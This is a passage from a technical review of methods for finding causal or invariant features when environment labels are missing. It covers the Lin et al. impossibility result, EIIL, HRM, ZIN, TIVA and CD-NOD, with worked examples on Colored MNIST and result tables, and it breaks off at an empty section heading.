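P(Xs) × P(Y | Xs) × P(Xv | Y, Xs) = P(Xv, Xs, Y)

which is just the rule for writing a joint distribution as a product, applied in a different order. If Y has several causes, the proof demotes one of them to a spurious feature and promotes the old spurious features to causes.

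The proof reproduces only the pooled distribution. It doesn't construct separate environments for the alternative model, so nothing shifts in that model. It also allows functions of any shape and lets the demoted cause depend on both Y and the promoted features.

The theorem therefore leaves several ways to find causal features without labels. Knowing that the mechanisms have a restricted form may rule out the alternative model. Side information, such as the time or place at which each row was recorded, can partly replace the labels. A method can also be right by luck or because it has a good built-in preference, such as one for the less predictive feature. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such preferences, since nothing in the pooled data supports them.

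The order of the data can also help, because the theorem applies only to the distribution of individual rows. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (2024) studies gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method for training neural networks, on a problem with stable and unstable signals. Training can recover the stable signal if each step uses a batch from one environment, but the solution is biased if each batch is a random sample of the pooled data, because every batch then comes from the same mixture of environments. So if rows arrive grouped by hospital, their order retains some of the information in the missing labels, and shuffling the rows destroys it.

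### Causal direction and disentanglement

Lin and colleagues compare their result to older ones about causal direction and disentanglement. The link with causal direction is very close, because the proof of Theorem 1 works for the same reason that X → Y and Y → X fitted equally well in the earlier Gaussian example.

The remedies are similar too. According to Montagna and Locatello, identifying a causal graph from a single distribution requires each variable to be a function of its causes plus independent noise, or some variation on this, such as applying a further function to the sum or letting the size of the noise depend on the causes. The alternative model in Theorem 1 will often violate such a restriction.

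Unsupervised disentanglement tries to learn the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the shape and colour of objects in pictures. Suppose two factors, a and b, are independent standard Gaussian variables. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussian variables. A model based on these two blends can produce the same pictures as one based on a and b, so the pictures alone cannot show which pair is real.

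Before they are pooled, data from several environments contain a comparison that could reveal causal direction, which data from a single distribution never do. Keeping one extra column for the environment label when merging the data may be enough to preserve that comparison.

### Impossibility results for graph data

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for data made up of networks, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. In its example, each network has two pieces that both indicate the network's label. The first piece is wrong 20% of the time in both environments, while the second is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Both are wrong 20% of the time in the pooled data, so exchanging their roles leaves that data unchanged. Any algorithm that picks the stable piece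 from the pooled data will therefore pick the unstable one if the roles are reversed. The label determines both pieces, so the stable piece is an effect rather than a cause. Missing environment labels thus affect the search for stable predictors as well as the search for causes.

Chen and colleagues propose two conditions meant to make the problem solvable. The first, variation sufficiency, requires each spurious feature's relation to the label to differ between at least two environments. Otherwise, even environment labels don't help. Zhou and colleagues similarly find that when γ, their measure of diversity, is zero, even unlimited labelled data can be insufficient to identify the stable features.

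The second condition, variation consistency, requires the stable piece to be more strongly related to the label than the unstable piece in every environment, or less strongly related in every environment. This excludes Chen and colleagues' own example, in which the unstable piece is more reliable in one environment and less reliable in the other. They write that the condition also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but there it holds whether X1 or X2 is the cause. If X1 is the cause, its match rate of 0.75 is below X2's rates of 0.8 and 0.9. If X2 is the cause, its match rate of 0.85 is above X1's rates of 0.8 and 0.7.

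Their positive theorem also assumes that an auxiliary model has already divided the data into two subsets whose spurious pieces share no information once the label is known. The two stories produce the same pooled data, so a method based on those data divides them the same way in both. If the theorem is correct, this assumption must therefore fail in one of the stories, and checking it would require knowing which piece is spurious.

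More is lost when the environments differ in their causal arrows as well as their mechanisms. With a single causal graph, data from one distribution can usually show which variables are directly linked, though not always in which direction. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) points out that pooled data from several graphs cannot show even which variables are linked. Interventions can reveal all the direct causes that a variable has in any of the graphs. If the graphs are all trees, this requires intervening on several variables at once, one more than the number of graphs. Without further assumptions, however, interventions cannot show which causes belong to which graph.

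### When mixing leaves a trace

The binary example is particularly hard because mixing two biased coins gives another biased coin, but a mixture of Gaussian distributions is generally not Gaussian. In the running example, suppose half the data come from an environment with t = 1 and half from one with t = 4. The pooled noise in X2 has a variance of 2.5, but its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 4.08 instead of the Gaussian value of 3. Someone who knew that the noise was Gaussian within each environment could infer that the data were a mixture. Without that knowledge, a single environment with heavy-tailed noise would explain the data equally well.

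*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) traces this type of inference to 1894, when Pearson modelled a population of crabs as a mixture of two normal distributions and so suggested that it contained hidden subpopulations.

*Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) proves that unlabelled environments can be separated in any linear model with Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders, if each environment changes the mechanism of at most one variable. The work is motivated by gene editing, which sometimes alters the wrong gene, so that a single experiment yields a mixture of interventions. For a fixed number of environments, an efficient algorithm recovers each one's mean, covariance and share of the data, but it needs more data when the changes are smaller.

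Recovering the environments does not reveal which variable changed. To identify that variable and recover the graph, Kumar and colleagues use a second dataset known to come from the undisturbed system and assume a version of faithfulness. Their method therefore relies on a partial environment label, and it narrows the graph only to an equivalence class, though a smaller one than data from one environment would give.

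Mixing can even make causal direction easier to identify. In the running example, pooling the two values of t makes the noise in X2 non-Gaussian but leaves it independent of Y. If we assume linear relations and independent noise, the reversed model, in which X2 causes Y, no longer fits. The direction between X1 and Y remains unknown because both are still Gaussian. With labels, the Mechanism Shift Score could determine exactly as much from the same two environments.

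*Causal Mixture Models* (Mameche, Kalofolias and Vreeken, 2025) studies a more general version, in which hidden groups affect different sets of variables. For example, some patients in a drug trial may respond to the drug while others are resistant. The method jointly infers the causal graph, the number of groups and which group each patient belongs to. In the paper's experiments, mixed data sometimes made causes and effects easier to distinguish.

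### One change or many

A hidden environment can also show up in the dependences between variables. If it changes the mechanisms of two variables, it acts as a hidden confounder of both, but if it changes only one variable's mechanism, it acts like additional noise in that variable.

Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020), in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*, use this to find the variables whose mechanisms differ between environments. They apply FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden confounders, to the pooled data. Under their assumptions, whenever FCI finds a confounded pair, the mechanisms of both variables differ. In gene data from two groups of ovarian cancer patients, merged without labels, BIRC3, a gene known to be disrupted in that disease, appeared in the most such pairs.

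This method cannot detect a single changed mechanism, because there is no second variable to pair it with. In both of Lin and colleagues' stories, only one mechanism changes. Sparse shifts are therefore less useful without labels. With labels, a change in one mechanism can reveal the direction of an arrow, but in pooled data the same change does not alter the pattern of dependences.

Even two changes can be ambiguous. If both s and t are higher in one environment of the running example, a row with an extreme value of X1 is more likely to have come from that environment, where X2 is also more spread out around Y. X1 and X2 are then dependent even among patients with the same Y. FCI would represent this dependence as an arrow from X1 to X2, not as a confounded pair, because X1 is already an indirect cause of X2.

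At the other extreme, Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations*, assume that the hidden environment affects every variable. They make no assumptions about the shape of the mechanisms, so what can be learned about causal structure depends on the number of environments. With 2^p environments, p binary variables can have any joint distribution without any causal arrows between them, because each environment can fix one combination of values. For binary Y, X1 and X2, eight environments are enough.

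Two environments are enough to produce the table of Lin and colleagues. Suppose Y is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in the other, and X1 and X2 independently equal Y with probabilities 0.75 and 0.85. The pooled data are the same as before, but no variable causes any other.

Pooled data can still reveal a lot when there are few environments and many variables. If two variables are independent within each of k environments, the table of their joint probabilities in any one environment has rank 1, so its rows are all multiples of one another. The pooled table is a weighted sum of k such tables, so its rank is at most k. A direct link between the variables will usually raise the rank above k if the table is large enough. A table for two binary variables has only two rows, so Mazaheri and colleagues first combine several variables into one with more possible values.

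They prove that the graph is identifiable up to its equivalence class, except in rare coincidental cases, if the number of variables is greater than

(Δ³ + 2Δ² + 4Δ + 2) × ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 2Δ² + 2Δ³

where Δ is the largest number of direct links that any variable has, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of environments, k, must be known, and there must be no other hidden confounders. With two environments and at most two links per variable, the formula requires more than 76 variables. This is a cautious bound, and in their experiments seven variables were often enough.

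With enough variables, the method can undo the confusion caused by pooling environments, but it identifies no more of the graph than data from a single environment would.

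## Methods that guess the environments from pooled data

When environment labels are missing, several methods divide the pooled data into artificial environments, or give some rows more weight than others, and then look for a predictor that is stable across these environments or weightings. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result applies to all of these methods, so any that finds the causal feature must rely on an extra assumption. Some assume that an ordinary model will learn the spurious feature first, and others assume that spurious features vary more than causal ones.

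### Splitting the data against a first model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL, which needs only features and targets:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and give each data point a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Adjust these probabilities to make the model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
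3. Train a new model on the two inferred environments with IRM or another method that uses environment labels.

The second step finds the split that makes the reference model look least invariant. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the target in 85% of the pooled data and shape in 75%, so the reference model relies on colour. The least invariant split for this model puts the rows where colour matches the target in one environment and the rest in the other. Shape still matches the target 75% of the time in both environments (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so invariant learning keeps shape and drops colour.

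This contrast is much sharper than the one between the real environments, where colour matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environment labels and 13.8% for ERM. The difference between EIIL and IRM is about as large as the variation between runs.

Creager and colleagues prove that this split is the most damaging one if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature. But EIIL drops whatever feature the reference model uses, whether or not it is causal. If the reference model relied on shape, EIIL would separate the rows by whether shape matches the target. Colour would then match the target 85% of the time in both environments, so the final model would use colour.

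The second step also has a useless solution. Putting all positive examples in one environment and all negative ones in the other makes the reference model look as bad as a useful split would, but no feature can then have a stable relation to the target. Creager and colleagues note that several splits can be optimal, and the objective does not exclude this one.

They also tested EIIL on two more realistic tasks. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs, and most training images show the birds against their usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other task was CivilComments. For both, the third step used GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment. The table gives accuracy in the worst-performing group:

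| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | GroupDRO with true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points relative to ERM. In Waterbirds, most images with an unusual background ended up in the same inferred environment, as intended.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Two other methods use a first model to expose the spurious feature, but they change the weight or number of examples instead of creating environments. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks at once. The first uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q, which gives more relative weight to examples the network already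 predicts well. If q is 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence and one with p = 0.04 keeps 20%.

The second network gives each example the weight

loss of the first network / (loss of the first network + loss of the second network)

An example that only the first network gets wrong has a weight near 1. If the first network has learned colour, these are mostly examples with an unusual colour, so the second network has to use something other than colour to classify them. Nam and colleagues tested this on their own coloured digits, where 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. Accuracy on images without the usual colour rose from 35% to 63%, compared with 60% for GroupDRO, which used colour labels.

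Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention* (FMI), discard examples instead of reweighting them. FMI first trains a model by ERM, then draws a subsample in which each class makes up half of the examples that receive the same prediction. A second model is trained on this subsample. If the first model uses colour, the subsample keeps all the examples where colour doesn't match the target and about 18% of the rest. Colour then carries no information about the target, while shape still matches it 75% of the time. Li and Xie compare this to an intervention that sets colour at random.

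Their theory assumes that the first model has learned the spurious feature. Unusually, they also propose a test of this assumption, which checks whether the target relates to the first model's output in the same way in the training data and in a sample from another environment. They recommend applying FMI if the relation has changed and keeping the ERM model otherwise. In their experiment, 200 images from a new environment were enough to reject the colour-based model.

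The test needs data from a second environment whose origin is known, so the procedure is no longer label-free. It can also wrongly pass a colour-based model if the second environment happens to have the same link between colour and target as the first. A model that mixes causes with effects may fail, as the ERM predictor (X1 + X2)/2 does in the running example when t changes. Failure shows that the model uses something unstable, but not that everything it uses is spurious, so applying FMI could also remove useful causal information.

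The results on Colored MNIST show what happens when the assumption fails. Li and Xie used three environments in which 10%, 20% and 90% of the images with a positive label were red, and held out each in turn:

| Held-out environment | Average share of red in training | ERM | FMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% red | 15% | 10.0% | 57.9% |
| 20% red | 50% | 53.3% | 47.5% |
| 10% red | 55% | 49.9% | 27.0% |

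FMI helped greatly in the first case, where colour was a strong but misleading signal. In the other two, the correlations between colour and label nearly cancelled out across the training environments, so colour was of little use for predicting the label. Li and Xie attribute the poor results there to the loss of training examples. Another explanation is that the first model learned shape, which FMI then removed. A model left with colour alone would do no better than chance in the second case and much worse than chance in the third, which roughly matches the results.

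### When colour is the cause

The most direct test of these assumptions compares Colored MNIST (CMNIST), where shape is the cause, with MCOLOR, a variant by Lin and colleagues where colour is the cause. The pooled training data follow the same pattern in both datasets, and in both test sets the spurious feature matches the target only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
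|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the causal feature alone | No, but needs to know the cause | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL relied on shape in both datasets and ERM relied mostly on colour, so each succeeded on one dataset and failed on the other. EIIL's success on CMNIST therefore depended on the spurious feature being the more predictive one. Only IRM, which used the true environment labels, did well on both.

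Colour in CMNIST is both the stronger signal and easy to learn, so the assumption behind Learning from failure seems to hold there, but the method still did poorly.

Creager and colleagues had already found the same weakness by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% were flipped, shape was a poor predictor and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. When less than 10% were flipped, shape predicted the target better than colour, so ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level with a reference model built to use only colour, but building that model requires knowing that colour is spurious.

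### Is the easily learned feature the spurious one?

There is good evidence that networks often learn spurious features first. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better results when they did not fully train the reference model, and they suspect that networks pick up background colour early. Nam and colleagues observed that when a misleading feature was easy to learn, the loss on examples that fit it quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the other examples rose at first and fell only later.

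But Nam and colleagues also swapped the roles of the two features, using coloured digits and photographs with artificial distortions. In each case, 99% of the training images followed the correlation. The table gives accuracy on test images without it:

| To be predicted | Misleading feature | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
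| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Distortion | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Distortion | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The network learned colour more easily than shape, both when colour was misleading and when it was the right answer. How easy a feature is to learn depends on the feature and the network, not on its causal role. Nam and colleagues call the harmless cases "benign" bias. Ordinary training already works in these cases, and a method that drops the easy feature can only make the results worse.

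Predictive strength does not reveal causal role either. In the running example with s = 1, a model that uses only the effect X2 has a loss of 2t/(2 + t), compared with 1 for a model that uses only the cause. The effect therefore predicts better than the cause if t is below 2 and worse if t is above 2. For example, a precise scan of a tumour may predict disease severity better than smoking history does, while a vague symptom may predict it worse.

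The assumption that ordinary training relies on the spurious feature probably looks more reliable on benchmarks than it is. Researchers usually notice a spurious feature because a model has relied on it, then build a dataset around that failure. Cases where ordinary training used the causal feature get less attention. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, add that such assumptions are hard to check because a spurious feature can be anything other than a direct cause.

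### Clustering by the unstable relation

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, start from a different assumption. Their method, HRM, takes a table of features, the targets and a chosen number of clusters, K. It alternates between guessing the environments and guessing which features are stable:

1. Start by treating every feature as unstable.
2. Cluster the rows by how the unstable features ψ predict the target, with a separate regression for each cluster. The clusters and regressions maximise the sum over all rows of log(q_1 h_1(y | ψ) + … + q_K h_K(y | ψ)), where q_j is the share of cluster j and h_j is a Gaussian density centred on its prediction.
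3. Treat the clusters as environments, and learn one predictor together with a selection weight between 0 and 1 for each feature. This step minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the number of features and a penalty on how much the gradient of the loss varies between clusters.
4. Treat features with low selection weights as unstable, and go back to step 2.

The gradient shows how the predictor would have to change to fit a cluster better. If the gradients differ, the best predictor differs between clusters, so the third step favours features that support the same predictor in every cluster.

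Liu and colleagues also argue that guessed environments can be better than recorded ones. In their example, a classifier must tell cats from dogs in photographs signed by the photographer. In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are by water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Most cat pictures carry Irma's signature in one environment and Eric's in the other. Comparing these environments shows that the signature is unreliable, but makes the background look stable. Splitting each environment into pictures with the usual background for the animal and pictures with the opposite one would show that the background is unreliable too.

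HRM's main assumption is that the unstable features' relation to the target changes between environments, while the causal features' relation to the target stays the same. It also assumes that the causal features add at least as much information when a predictor moves to another environment as when it stays in its own. Together, these assumptions amount to the hypothesis that causal features shift less than spurious ones. Because HRM uses this hypothesis to find causal features, its output cannot be evidence for the hypothesis.

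Liu and colleagues prove that if the clusters are right, the third step finds the right features, and that if the features are right, some optimal clustering is also right. This does not guarantee that the loop will reach the right features from a wrong start. In the binary table behind CMNIST and MCOLOR, the loop could settle on either shape or colour as the stable feature, because either choice produces clusters that support it. If the loop treats colour as unstable, it can separate rows by whether colour matches the target, which makes shape look stable. Separating rows by whether shape matches the target likewise makes colour look stable.

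HRM worked well in simulations that satisfied its assumptions. In one, five features caused the target and five were effects of it, with a different amount of noise in each environment. The table gives the prediction error in the first training environment and in the most distant test environment:

| Method | First training environment | Most distant test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.24 | 0.98 |
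| EIIL | 0.04 | 3.51 |
| IRM with true labels | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| HRM | 0.32 | 0.34 |

EIIL did much worse than ERM in the distant environment, apparently because it relied more on the effects. One would expect this if its reference model had relied heavily on the causes. Repeating the loop also mattered for HRM, whose error in the distant environment was 0.53 with only one pass.

On real data about car insurance, incomes and house prices, HRM was the best method in 16 of 18 test environments, ahead even of IRM with environment labels. In the insurance data, Liu and colleagues had created an unstable correlation between the customer's sex and the decision to buy. The house prices are a more natural test because the environments were the periods when the houses were built, but predicting prices well does not show that the selected features are causes.

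HRM works with measured features, not images or text. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to neural networks. The extended method still looks for environments across which the relation between the unstable features and the target varies as much as possible.

Huang, Liao and colleagues, in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, replace the clusters with one network that has a separate output, or head, for each environment. Their method, EDNIL, assigns each row to the head that predicts it best. Three terms guide the training of this network:

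- the first makes the heads specialise, so that the inferred environments differ
- the second keeps the environments independent of the target, which rules out the useless split into positive and negative examples
- the third keeps the loss of the current invariant model similar across environments, so that they do not separate along the features it uses.

A second network learns from the inferred environments with IRM, and training alternates between the two networks. Huang and colleagues tested EDNIL on census data, resampled so that race and sex predicted income in the training data and the relation reversed in the test data. EDNIL reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for EIIL, 40.7% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM with ideal labels. Without the second term, EDNIL's accuracy fell to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's, so the useless split is also a problem in practice.

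EDNIL depends less than EIIL on what the first model learned, but it still cannot distinguish the two stories behind the binary table. In both stories, the environments are independent of the target and the causal feature has a stable relation to the target, so either story can satisfy all three terms.

### Do the constructed environments carry any signal?

Researchers still use guessed environments in larger systems. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* to generate additional training data for industrial applications. Their method penalises differences in loss between environments, as V-REx does. Two of their four datasets came with recorded conditions or batches. To create environments for the other two, they clustered data from Scania trucks by the errors of a preliminary classifier, and MetroPT-3, a set of sensor readings, by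 a summary of its features.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether these environments were more than arbitrary groups. They measured the mutual information between the environment and each feature, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and required at least one feature to reach 0.05 nats (a unit of information). The clustered environments passed, with 0.40 nats for Scania and 0.63 for MetroPT-3.

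This check shows that the environments are related to the features, but stable prediction depends on how the relation between features and target differs between environments. Clusters built from features will be predictable from those features. For example, sorting patients by height would pass the check but reveal nothing about whether smoking or weight loss is the more stable predictor of cancer. The true environments of the binary CMNIST example would fail the check, because shape and colour are each evenly split in both environments. Neither has any mutual information with the environment, although the relation between colour and target differs between the two environments.

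As a second check, Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. On simulated jet engines with recorded operating conditions, the best setting reduced the prediction error from 111.5 to 107.6, a drop of about four times the variation between runs. On MetroPT-3, with clustered environments, the error varied between 0.48 and 0.58 without a clear pattern, and they acknowledge that the differences between settings were comparable to the variation between runs. The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore much weaker for the guessed environments.

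Comparing the feature–target relation across guessed environments would be more relevant, but methods such as EIIL use the target to create the split, so they will find large differences even in data from a single environment. For example, the split of CMNIST into 100% and 0% colour matches would look the same if the dataset had never had separate environments.

### How the methods are tuned

Every method here has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or how long to train the first model. Accuracy on data like the training data is a poor way to choose them, because using spurious features raises it. In the census experiment, the broken version of EDNIL scored 91.8% on test data with the same correlations as the training data, while the full version scored 80.7%. Huang and colleagues tuned on a tenth of the training data, which requires no group labels, but choosing by accuracy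 alone on such data would favour the broken version.

Other experiments used information that a label-free method is not supposed to have. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by its accuracy in the worst group of a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. In their own version of the census experiment, they tried 20 settings per method and kept the one that did best on the test data, which they say would not be possible in a real application. EIIL reached 78.8% that way. Huang and colleagues later reported 70.2% for it under a slightly milder shift. The tuning may explain part of the difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

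For Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues reused the standard IRM settings without further tuning, and they describe results obtained with settings taken from earlier work as optimistic. Li and Xie tuned FMI on the same task by holding out one training environment at a time. This tuning requires environment labels, although FMI's training procedure does not.

A few labelled examples from the test environment can supply most of the missing information. Suppose one model uses shape, another uses colour, and we have 20 such examples. On CMNIST, the shape model should get about 15 right and the colour model about 2. On MCOLOR, the shape model should get about 2 right and the colour model about 17. Twenty examples are therefore enough to choose between the models, which is impossible with any amount of pooled data alone. If a method is tuned on such examples, its success may come from the validation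 data rather than from the environments it guessed.

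## What extra information makes identification possible again

The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues applies to datasets that contain only features and targets. Real datasets often contain more, such as the date of each record, the order of the rows, or which patients saw the same doctor. None of these is an environment label, but each can help decide whether X1 or X2 causes Y in the binary table. A method has to assume more when it has less of this information.

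### Time, place and other side information

Lin and colleagues propose a method, ZIN, for datasets with an auxiliary variable Z, such as time or location. A function ρ assigns each row to one of K environments and may use only Z to do so. ZIN then looks for a representation Φ and a predictor ω that solve

min over Φ, ω of max over ρ, ω_1, …, ω_K of R(ω, Φ) + λ × Σ_k [R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ)]

R is the loss on all the data, and R_k is the part from environment k. Each bracket measures how much a predictor fitted to environment k alone would improve on the shared one. The maximisation finds the split by Z that makes this improvement largest, and the minimisation drops features that allow a large improvement. EIIL also searches for the most damaging split, but it can assign each row to an environment separately.

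Suppose the rows of the binary table have dates, and environment 2 came after environment 1. If X1 is the cause, it matches Y 75% of the time on every date, so no split by date penalises it. X2 gets a penalty because its match rate rises from 80% to 90%. If X2 is the cause, only X1 gets a penalty, so the dates distinguish the two cases. The penalty is small, though, so if X1 is the cause and the loss is entropy, λ must be above about 24 before X1 alone scores better than both features together.

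ZIN's guarantee rests on two conditions. H(Y | A) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know A.

- Invariance condition: H(Y | causes, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | causes) for every ρ. Once we know the causes, no split by Z helps to predict Y.
- Variation condition: for every spurious feature Xj, some ρ gives H(Y | Xj) − H(Y | Xj, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant. At least one split by Z changes how the feature predicts Y.

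Lin and colleagues prove that, given these two conditions, three further assumptions and a suitable λ, the objective is lowest for exactly the set of causes. They also prove that ZIN fails if either condition is false. If the invariance condition is false, some split penalises the causes, and leaving out a cause lowers the objective. If the variation condition is false, some spurious feature improves prediction without any penalty, so ZIN keeps it.

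The invariance condition explains why Z must not contain the target. Splitting the data by Y fixes Y within each group, so even the causes of Y look unstable. The same problem arises when each row gets its own weight, as in EIIL. Z must also not be a direct cause or an effect of Y. For example, the date would be a bad choice for data that span the change in the definition of sepsis. Choosing Z therefore takes some knowledge of the causal graph.

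One of the further assumptions, that adding a second feature never removes the penalty on a spurious one, is more restrictive than it looks. If only s changes over time in the running example, X2 is unstable on its own but stable together with X1, so ZIN would select both. Lin and colleagues expect the assumption to hold in most cases because targets are usually noisy, but it fails in this example even though Y is noisy.

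In one simulation, the cause predicted the target correctly 90% of the time, while the spurious feature agreed with the target 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN, given the time, reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM with true labels reached 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. Another simulation used map coordinates, only one of which affected the spurious correlation:

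| Information used to split the data | Condition violated | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| The relevant coordinate | None | 77.2% |
| The irrelevant coordinate | Variation | 16.8% |
| The features | Invariance | 26.0% |
| The features and the target | Invariance | 58.9% |

The conditions also helped to explain results on real data. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them in Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy and EIIL 64.8%. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z, but 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues say ZIN did worse with climate variables because climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the invariance condition.

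Their test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is harder to interpret. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, and smiling was correlated with gender. With seven other annotations as Z, ZIN raised accuracy in the worst test environment from ERM's 47.6% to 67.3%. But one of the annotations was high cheekbones, which may well be an effect of the target, since a smile raises the cheeks. If so, ZIN did well even though its conditions did not hold.

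### Features unrelated to the target

Tan and colleagues try to find a suitable Z among the features, so that nobody has to choose it. Their method, TIVA, looks for features that are independent of Y. Under faithfulness, such a feature cannot be an effect of Y, and it adds no information about Y once we know the direct causes, so it satisfies ZIN's invariance condition. Tan and colleagues still have to assume the variation condition, which requires the relation between each spurious feature and Y to change with the independent feature.

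Dieting could play this role, since it affects weight but not lung cancer. Splitting patients by whether they diet would show that weight loss is an unstable predictor. This is compatible with the impossibility result because it assumes faithfulness. If weight loss caused cancer, dieting would generally be correlated with cancer too, so data without that correlation rule out weight loss as a cause.

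The theorem still has a gap. A model that uses smoking, weight loss and dieting together has a stable relation to cancer, because dieting explains the difference between the two groups. This model has no penalty and predicts better than smoking alone. ZIN's assumption that a second feature never removes a penalty is always false when the final model can use the feature that defines the environments, so the theorem requires that the final model not have access to that feature.

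TIVA also does not prove that the features it keeps are causes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that in one of their example graphs, the conditional independences are consistent with either an arrow from X1 to Y or one from Y to X1. An effect whose relation to the target never varies would therefore be mistaken for a cause.

TIVA has two ways of finding independent features. For tables, it trains a predictor with a gate on each feature and penalises the number of open gates. The features whose gates close define the environments. However, a feature that is uncorrelated with the target can keep its gate open if it improves the prediction. In the running example, let D = N(0, 1) stand for dieting and let X2 = Y + D + N(0, 1). A predictor based on X1, X2 and D has a loss of 0.5, and dropping D raises this to 0.67. Unless the penalty per gate exceeds 0.17, D's gate stays open and TIVA does not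 use D to define the environments, even though D is the feature required for this.

For images, TIVA trains a network to summarise each example so that the summary helps reconstruct the image but does not help a second network predict the target. This aims more directly at making the summary independent of the target.

The results were uneven. In the hardest of six simulated settings, the version with gates reached 34.8% in the worst environment, compared with ZIN's 64.7%. On CelebA, it reached 45.7%, slightly below ERM, while the version for images reached 60.3%. On land cover, both versions reached about 68%, slightly better than ZIN.

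### Order in time

Many datasets come from one place over a long period, during which the mechanisms drift. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses time in place of the environment label. Its method, CD-NOD, adds time to the dataset as an extra variable and tests which other variables depend on it. From this it infers the links in the causal graph, their directions and how the mechanisms change.

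Suppose s drifts in the running example. The distributions of X1 and Y both change over time, but Y is independent of time given X1. If Y caused X1, time would have to act on Y directly, and Y would still depend on time given X1. The data therefore show that X1 causes Y.

If u, the noise variance of Y, also drifts, Y depends on time in either causal direction, and this test fails. CD-NOD can then check whether the changes are independent. In the true direction, P(X1) depends only on s and P(Y|X1) only on u. In the reverse direction, the variance of Y is s + u and the slope of X1 on Y is s/(s + u), so both change whenever either s or u does. If s and u drift independently, only the true direction shows independent changes.

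*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains that CD-NOD also allows hidden confounders, but only if they are functions of time or, when there are several datasets, of the dataset. Air pollution can meet this condition, but occupation cannot.

The graph must also stay the same throughout. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) points out that CD-NOD can detect changes in the strength of a relation, but not links that appear, vanish or reverse. Such changes happen on a road, where a braking car affects the driver behind only while the two share a lane. CD-NOD would also miss a change in how long the driver behind takes to react if the size of the reaction stayed the same.

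When the environment changes abruptly at unrecorded times, the order of the rows can still help if each environment lasts for a while, because neighbouring rows then usually come from the same one. Suppose that neighbouring rows of the binary table always do. If X1 is the cause, X2 matches Y in both rows of a pair with probability (0.8² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.725, slightly more than the 0.85² = 0.7225 expected for unrelated rows, while X1 shows no such excess. If X2 is the cause, the excess appears in X1 instead. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 23,000 pairs, and it could not be detected in shuffled data of any size.

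A hidden Markov model describes ordered data with an unobserved regime that persists or switches at each step with fixed probabilities. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* mentions a method that uses this idea to recover independent hidden sources without observing the regimes. If the regime were drawn independently for each row, the order of the rows would provide no information about it.

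*Discovering Mixtures of Structural Causal Models from Time Series Data* (Varambally, Ma and Yu, 2023) considers a dataset of many time series, each generated by one of several causal models. The method jointly estimates the models and the probability that each series came from each model. Because every series contains many observations from the same model, it gives far more evidence about which model generated it than a single row would.

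### Rows that share an environment

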